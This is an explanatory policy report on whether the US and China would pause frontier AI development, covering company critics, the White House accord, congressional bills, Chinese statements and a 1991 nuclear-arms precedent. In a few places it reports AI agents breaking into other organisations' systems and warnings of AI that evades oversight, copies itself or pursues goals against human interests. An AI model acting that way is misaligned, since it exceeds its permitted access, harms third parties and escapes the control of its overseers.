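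The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it questioned opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because it could become cover for ordinary collusion. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which had already opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a safety pause. Such guidance would reduce the uncertainty, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

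### Critics who want the companies to stop anyway

Some critics regard the conditions as an excuse to continue. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then delay this by 84 days. He calls this assumption optimistic, and Gould and Bostock's model gives a delay of only 37 days. His main objection is that Anthropic wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but will not wait that long alone. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

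Competition was the obstacle for Anthropic here, not antitrust law, which lets a company wait 90 days on its own. In October, OpenAI was level with Anthropic and Google was about six weeks behind, so Anthropic might have lost its place at the front if it had waited much longer. Whether that would be bad for anyone else depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than the companies that would replace it.

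Many people doubt that Anthropic is careful enough. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the promise the company withdrew in February. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so although they agreed that Anthropic was being inconsistent, they may not agree on what it should do about it.

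The order of events also troubles critics. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic dropped its last binding commitment, raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed to go public and only then warned that the technology might be becoming too dangerous to build. One would expect this sequence from a company that makes promises only when keeping them takes little sacrifice. It also fits Amodei's account that AI began advancing much faster in the summer and that this changed his mind.

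Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that by resisting regulation for years, they created the competitive pressure that they now say leaves them no choice, and that the race "might not have escalated" if they had tried to turn their voluntary commitments into law (Atlas Daily reports the interview). This criticism applies to some companies more than others. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI while there was no federal law.

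His general answer to these critics is a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company that adopts a responsible practice puts pressure on its competitors to copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, for example, followed Anthropic's almost immediately. But that practice is easy to copy, and no company has yet matched a more demanding one, such as delaying training, in the same way.

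Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this undermines the strategy, because a leader that pulls its rivals towards better safety practices also pulls them towards superintelligence. Amodei also accepts that a company can have some of the same influence from second place, so Mowshowitz sees less reason for a company to race to be first.

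### Critics who see regulatory capture

Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Trent wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing but said that a handful of entities must not control it.

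Anthropic could afford mandatory tests and embedded evaluators more easily than a small competitor could. But some of what Amodei asks for is not what a company seeking protection would usually want. As Mowshowitz quotes him, states should mostly be free to set stricter rules than federal law does, and complying with federal law should not shield a company from liability for the harm it causes. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also burden the leading developer most, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A follower could use that time to catch up.

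## What the United States government has said and done

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would need a law, and a pause that included China would need an agreement between governments. By early December 2026 the US government had not passed such a law or reached such an agreement, but it had begun pressing frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and members of Congress had drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

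In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which treats AI as a contest for global dominance and aims to remove rules that slow American developers. That September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He rejected global governance of AI again at a summit in India in February 2026, this time in the name of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

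Kratsios rejected control by an international body. The United States and China could agree to pause without creating one, so his statements leave open whether the United States would accept such a deal.

### The President

Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown on 26 September 2026, the day after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He likened the warnings about AI to global warming and the allegation that his 2016 campaign colluded with Russia, both of which he calls hoaxes. He said the people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also opposed working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

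A lead is a good reason not to share technology, but a weaker reason to refuse a mutual pause, which would preserve the American lead by freezing both countries' progress, at least until one of them cheated. The two countries would not have to combine their research, but each would have to let the other check that it had stopped, and Trump may object to allowing such checks too.

Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" is also hard to reconcile with the published measurements, which put the best Chinese open-weight models three to seven months behind. Trump may know more than outsiders do about unreleased models. But if the lead is long, the United States could pause alone for a while without losing it, and if it is short, a mutual freeze would preserve a lead that the United States might otherwise soon lose.

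The comparison with hoaxes suggests that Trump thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. A leader who believes that and highly values winning is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Trump's other statements are less dismissive. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no safety mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also presents the two leaders as far apart and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

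"Super intelligence" here is the administration's new name for AI. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the older term in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI far beyond human ability. An American official who offers to cooperate on super intelligence may be talking about ordinary chatbots, so negotiators would need to settle the definition before agreeing to any halt.

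### His advisers and the Treasury Secretary

The White House science adviser gave the bluntest response to the companies' September appeal, telling them that they are free to stop if they believe their products are dangerous. This is a paraphrase from the Times of India's *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), so the exact wording may have been milder.

Each company is free to stop by itself, but that does not reduce the competitive pressure the companies had complained about. Antitrust law also leaves them much less free to stop together. If the administration wanted to leave the decision to the companies, it could at least have told them which agreements it would tolerate.

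Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in mid-September that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that America had to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports his remarks, citing Reuters. The two goals are compatible as long as the rules do not take up much of the developers' time. Bessent did not say which goal he would put first if they did.

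Vice President JD Vance told an audience on 29 September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took the same position and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety when they signed a voluntary accord that day. When Amodei proposed legislation two months later, Sacks called it regulatory capture. He accepts companies restraining themselves but objects when one of them asks the government to restrain them all, even though government restraint is what would keep a company from having to pause alone.

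### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September is the administration's main response to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Trump signed it with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

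1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
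4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may make its models more capable, and Mascellino mentions no such limit among the other terms. An auditor who found a serious fault might cause a delay, but the company's own board would oversee the repair.

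The accord creates no legal duties. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and that the signatories commit to them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

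All five of the large American developers in Epoch AI's compute estimates signed, so the accord would have met even a 100 per cent threshold among them. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had refused to support a slowdown two weeks earlier, signed too. This fits Barrett's finding that agreements attract nearly everyone when they require little. It shows that the President can get the necessary people into one room, but not how many of the six would sign a pause. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to discuss pacing, although the President's signature on a voluntary document doesn't protect them from an antitrust suit.

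On the day AI CEOs signed a voluntary safety pact, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December the force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring companies to get its approval before releasing an advanced model.

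If that description is right, the administration is doing more than its talk of self-policing suggests. But control over releases is much weaker than control over development, since a company can keep training and using a model that the government won't let it sell.

### The Speaker and Congress

In Congress's best-known answer, on 15 September, House Speaker Johnson said that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Whether the United States would lose its edge depends on how long the moratorium lasts. If China needs three to eight months to catch up, as Gan's formula suggests, a two-month moratorium would only shorten the American lead, while a year-long one would probably end it. His argument about China also assumes that China would not pause, so it doesn't apply to a moratorium that China joins.

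The Speaker's view matters more than another member's because he largely decides which bills the House debates. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Three serious bills on frontier AI had been proposed by 4 December. Hashim and colleagues find that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

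| Bill | Put forward by | What distinguishes it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law; first version proposed in July |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capability grows | Discussion draft |
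| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced AI development | Introduced in September, not law |

All four bills would bind the United States alone. None of their reported provisions depends on another country acting first or would lapse if China refused to follow. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

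Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act, wanted audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk for the largest developers, under uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. He said the bill would also keep the United States the global leader in AI, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Trahan, who cosponsored that version, has since dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. Neither version calls for a slowdown, so the fear of losing to China is a weak objection to either.

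The MONITOR Act could slow releases, depending on how quickly the regulator worked. It might also keep a foreign model off the American market, but an American licensing requirement could not stop a company in China from training one.

The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three Commerce Department bills that explicitly includes a power to control the pace of AI development. If the final text gave the regulator enough discretion, the regulator could adjust the limits to China's conduct, as the AI Futures Project suggested in August. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028.

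The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the bill in Congress closest to a unilateral national pause. It would stop American developers regardless of what Chinese developers did, so the Speaker's objection applies to it in full. Its supporters could reply that a law already in force would show Beijing that America meant to stop. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would stop the work its sponsors consider most dangerous and leave more of the industry running, but it would still bind only American developers.

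A law like the SAFE AI draft would also let the President make a credible conditional pledge. A promise to pause is credible only if the government can make its companies stop, and no existing federal statute was written for that purpose. If Trump and Xi agreed on a pause, American developers might challenge the order in court while Chinese developers complied, or Beijing might fear such a challenge.

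### Would Washington pause if Beijing did?

None of these statements included conditions on which the United States would pause together with China. An official who wanted to keep that possibility open could have said, for example, that American developers would stop if China let inspectors count its chips. Johnson and Bessent explained why America should not fall behind, but not what it would do if China agreed to stop as well. Their position is equally compatible with accepting a mutual pause and with wanting to win whatever China does.

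Trump has come closer to refusing a mutual pause. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports his refusal alongside the announcement of the accord, a week after he met Xi. Yet the White House had just said that the two governments would open a channel for reporting AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He will apparently accept limited dealings with China over AI, and reporting an accident is a much smaller concession than giving up a lead.

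Trump was also speaking to several audiences. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the political committee aligned with him, and Brockman and his wife gave it 25 million dollars. But 55 per cent of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good, and midterm elections were due on 3 November. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules after those elections, so the campaign does not fully explain his position. His stance on domestic oversight changed more, moving in about ten weeks from leaving regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*) to deadlines for auditors.

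Chinese readers also see what he and the companies tell Americans. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". If officials in Beijing believe the same of Washington, they have little reason to expect the United States to keep to a pause, and in an assurance game that doubt is enough to make them race. If Washington published its conditions for a pause, Beijing could test that belief by meeting them, and Washington would be committed to nothing unless Beijing met them.

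## What China has said, and what the two governments have agreed

The Chinese government has not published conditions for a pause either. Foreign reports often attribute to "China" what a newspaper or laboratory director said, which makes the government's position harder to work out. Xi's speeches and official documents set policy, and ministry spokespeople give the government's agreed answer to a question. State newspapers argue the government's case more freely. Scientists and company heads speak for themselves, although some also advise the government.

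### Xi and the official documents

China's official position, that AI should develop quickly and stay under human control, has changed little since 2023. In October of that year, its Global AI Governance Initiative said that AI must always remain under human control. In July 2025, the government released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which asked countries to build more computing infrastructure, cooperate on open-source AI and use AI more widely in industry. The plan also asked for risk assessments, safety testing and stricter management of riskier systems, but it set no limit on AI's capabilities or how fast they may advance.

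The government had reasons to want to move quickly. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2025 message to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, mentions DeepSeek's recent successes, more than two years of American and allied chip controls, and economic pressure at home and abroad.

In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech treats his appearance as further evidence of how much AI mattered to the government. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Chan reports that Xi called for more such efforts and criticised American curbs on sharing technology. The American employees published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter eleven days after the conference opened. The next day, Hajdari (2026) wrote in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting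 to slow down.

Xi returned to the subject when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's report (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The 2023 initiative used nearly the same phrase, so his use of it is weak evidence that the warnings of 2026 changed his mind. Taken literally, the phrase would oblige China to stop if its developers could no longer be sure of controlling their models, but Xi did not draw that conclusion.

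Translation adds another uncertainty. The head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a security minister who uses it may be thinking of espionage, hacking or political stability at least as much as AI that escapes control.

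Xi wants the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The United States has rejected central control of AI by international bodies, so a pause would probably have to come from direct talks between the two governments. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though it confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. Its draft export controls would give the government more say over what developers release abroad, but not over what they train at home.

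### The foreign ministry's reply to the call for a slowdown

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, a journalist asked about it at the foreign ministry's regular briefing. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development".

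This is the nearest thing to an official answer, and it neither accepts nor refuses a slowdown. Amodei had called for global pacing, which he said would require China's cooperation, and for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Guo could have been objecting to either proposal.

Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American technological supremacy. Guo's quoted remarks support the charge of fearmongering, but not the claim about its purpose. The state press made that claim, and the commerce ministry had come close to it a few days earlier, when it responded to American accusations about distillation by saying that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

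### State media

Global Times was much blunter than Guo. In an editorial on 13 September, it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In Qi's article, which it published three days later, experts said that the American executives who wanted to slow down and the American politicians who refused a moratorium were all trying to contain China and preserve American dominance.

The three experts gave somewhat different reasons. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, blamed zero-sum thinking and said Americans expect others to do to them what they would do to others. He also said that no country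 could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate, which suggests he is open to some form of agreement.

Amodei did ask for tighter limits on China, which gives the containment reading some basis. But a company can want to hold back a competitor and also be right that the technology is dangerous. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic had already paused some training that summer, and in November it delayed its next model. Altman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost". These steps were small, so Ma may still be right about the companies' motives, but his prediction was wrong.

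In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal and a more authoritative publication than Global Times, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for slowing down. But the article is hard to reconcile with the claim, based on Global Times, that Beijing thinks the danger is an American invention.

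### What scientists and company heads think

The most quoted Chinese response to the calls for a slowdown came from Gao Wen, who runs Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, the South China Morning Post reported the next day. He opposed "restrictions that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another". International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) describes the Chinese researchers as preferring targeted safeguards.

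Gao would, however, allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This overlaps with what worries Amodei most, AI that builds its own successors, and the panellists agreed that the industry already had to deal with it. But Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the panel, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. If he is right, regulators who waited for proof that a particular system was dangerous could act too late.

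Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should determine the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. But aviation regulators do sometimes order a complete halt. In March 2019, China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and other countries soon followed. That halt covered one type of aircraft with a record of accidents, which is close to what Gao would accept for AI and much narrower than a pause on all frontier development.

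In September, Eric Xu of Huawei said that Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks American laboratories were reporting and should speed up (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if they took his advice. But he may be right that fear of a model depends partly on having built one. In that case, a follower would still want to race after the leader had begun to prefer a mutual pause.

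Other Chinese companies are already pursuing the kind of AI that Amodei wants to slow. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined Western companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, and the promise does not depend on what rivals do.

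Several prominent Chinese scientists have gone much further than Gao. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan joined Western scientists in signing a statement of red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed the Future of Life Institute's call to ban work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. These statements are not conditional pledges, because the limits they propose would apply to everyone and the signatories control no frontier laboratory.

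The signatories have access to the government. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. Yao and Xue are also leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders have credibly claimed official support, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its exact relationship with the government unclear. Gao also advises the government, so officials hear both sides, and we can't tell from their advisers' opinions which side they believe.

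### The September summit

The two governments began working towards an agreement on AI well before the American companies asked for one. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

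China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States that September. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Including AI in trade talks brings it to the attention of senior officials, but also makes it easier for either side to give up safety measures in exchange for tariff cuts or exports.

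Xi then met Trump in Washington on 24 September. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that lists two results on AI. The countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the November deadline.

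China's foreign ministry confirmed both results, a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Its statement also included plans for a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two leaders. Two days after the statement, China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

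An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. It would do much less to support a pause, because each side would report its own incidents and the channel could not reveal a secret training run. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong said that the two countries still needed to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they had to report.

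### Shenzhen and what comes next

In October, the US and China were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of their leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Xi argued for it again on the eve of the meeting, while new American chip curbs and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive dominated the news (Stan (2026), *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The leaders were friendly in Shenzhen but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

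The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend an understanding of November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

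| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents | Agreed, but status unclear |
| Dialogue | Next exchange by November | AI dialogue in November | No known separate session in November |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | Absent from Xinhua's report of the meeting | Known from Bessent's account |
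| "Joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump | Absent from Xinhua's report of the meeting | Undefined |

Whether the governments kept to their November date depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times wrote that the White House probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where they did discuss AI. But Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI, according to the South China Morning Post report that Kanchwala cites. If the aim is to define an AI accident, a brief discussion between presidents is a poor substitute for a working session.

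Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to decide there what happens to a tariff truce, and that could crowd out discussion of AI or give them a reason to announce something easy.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China could probably accept the principle that humans must stay in control, since Xi already states it in almost the same words. Trump's opposition to global rules may be the greater obstacle. The compact as announced would not limit the pace of development.

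### Would China join a pause?

Many people assume that China would never accept a deal that fixed it in second place. Global Times' talk of containment and the commerce ministry's complaint about monopoly support this assumption. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to keep the other from controlling a technology it depends on. She said it is unclear from Beijing's point of view what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips.

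The strength of this objection depends on the terms of the pause. If both countries stopped where they stood, China would remain a few months behind throughout the pause. If both instead agreed not to go beyond the level the United States had reached, China could catch up before stopping. That would remove the complaint about second place, and the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires this kind of concession from the leader. But the United States would have to give up the lead that Trump cites as his reason for not slowing down.

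Many people also think Beijing would keep going during an American pause and overtake the United States. Xu's advice to speed up fits this view, and China is probably close enough to catch up within months. But a government that expected to gain so much might have welcomed Amodei's essay, or at least kept quiet. The hostile reaction suggests that Chinese commentators thought more about the restrictions on China that Amodei had coupled with the slowdown than about the opportunity. Because those restrictions could explain the hostility, it doesn't rule out a plan to exploit an American pause.

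The *Qiushi* article, the scientists' red lines and Xi's insistence on human control are also evidence that the fear of losing control is shared. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that this shared fear is enough of a basis for agreement, because neither government gains if AI evades oversight or starts to copy itself. She proposes that the two sides agree on early warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, and on which work must slow or stop when they appear, rather than negotiate a general speed limit. Inspection would not have to be perfect, as long as the chance of being caught and the consequences were enough to deter cheating.

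Her plan is closer to Gao's position than the headlines about the Hong Kong forum suggest, since both would target particular dangers and leave other development alone. It also responds to Xue's warning, because it would restrain development before a model crossed the line. The two governments would still have to agree on how early to act, and a country that was behind would have reason to prefer acting later.

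These views can all be partly right, and the first example in the game theory section shows how they interact. In that example, a mutual pause was worth 4, racing alone 3 and a mutual race 2. If being held in second place lowered the value of a mutual pause for China to 2.5, racing alone would be worth more, and China would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If fear of losing control then lowered the value of either kind of race by 1, racing alone would be worth only 2, and China would again prefer to keep a pause that the United States was keeping. Pause terms that were better for China could have the same effect.

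No Chinese official has said publicly whether China would pause if the United States did, what it would do if the United States paused alone, or whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

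## The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives: restraint without a treaty

If Washington and Beijing each wait for the other to publish its conditions for a pause, they may wait indefinitely. Either could instead take a limited step and invite the other to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in autumn 1991, and within months they were withdrawing thousands of nuclear weapons without a treaty.

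### Bush's speech and Gorbachev's answer

On the evening of 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on live television. Most of the weapons he gave up were tactical, meaning short-range arms for use on or near a battlefield. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, list three kinds of measure in the speech:

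- Cuts that the United States would make whatever Moscow did. It would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. It would also take its long-range bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles.
- Steps that Bush invited the Soviet Union to take, including similar withdrawals on land and at sea.
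- Subjects for talks, such as eliminating all land-based missiles with multiple warheads and dismantling warheads safely.

Bush had telephoned the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, that morning. The White House's declassified *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991) records that Gorbachev asked whether Bush was acting unilaterally and calling on the Soviet side to consider its own steps. Bush said he was. Gorbachev replied that much still needed clarifying, but that his answer was positive in principle. When he asked whether the plan covered nuclear testing, Bush said, "We're reluctant on testing."

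Gorbachev gave his full answer on 5 October. He matched most of the tactical cuts, halted Soviet nuclear tests for a year, and promised to keep only 5,000 long-range warheads, although START, the treaty he and Bush had signed in July, allowed 6,000. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991), by Gorbachev's adviser, includes a paper that Gorbachev handed to Bush on 29 October. The paper lists 503 long-range missiles, with 1,154 warheads, to come off alert, and sets deadlines for destroying tactical warheads, from 1995 for naval weapons to 2000 for artillery shells. The offer was slightly smaller than it looked, because some of the missiles counted had already been deactivated, as American intelligence analysts noted that month in *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (The Black Vault).

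Gorbachev offered to take two further steps if the United States did the same. Both countries would destroy all their naval tactical weapons, not just bring them ashore, and would put the nuclear bombs and missiles of their tactical air units into storage.

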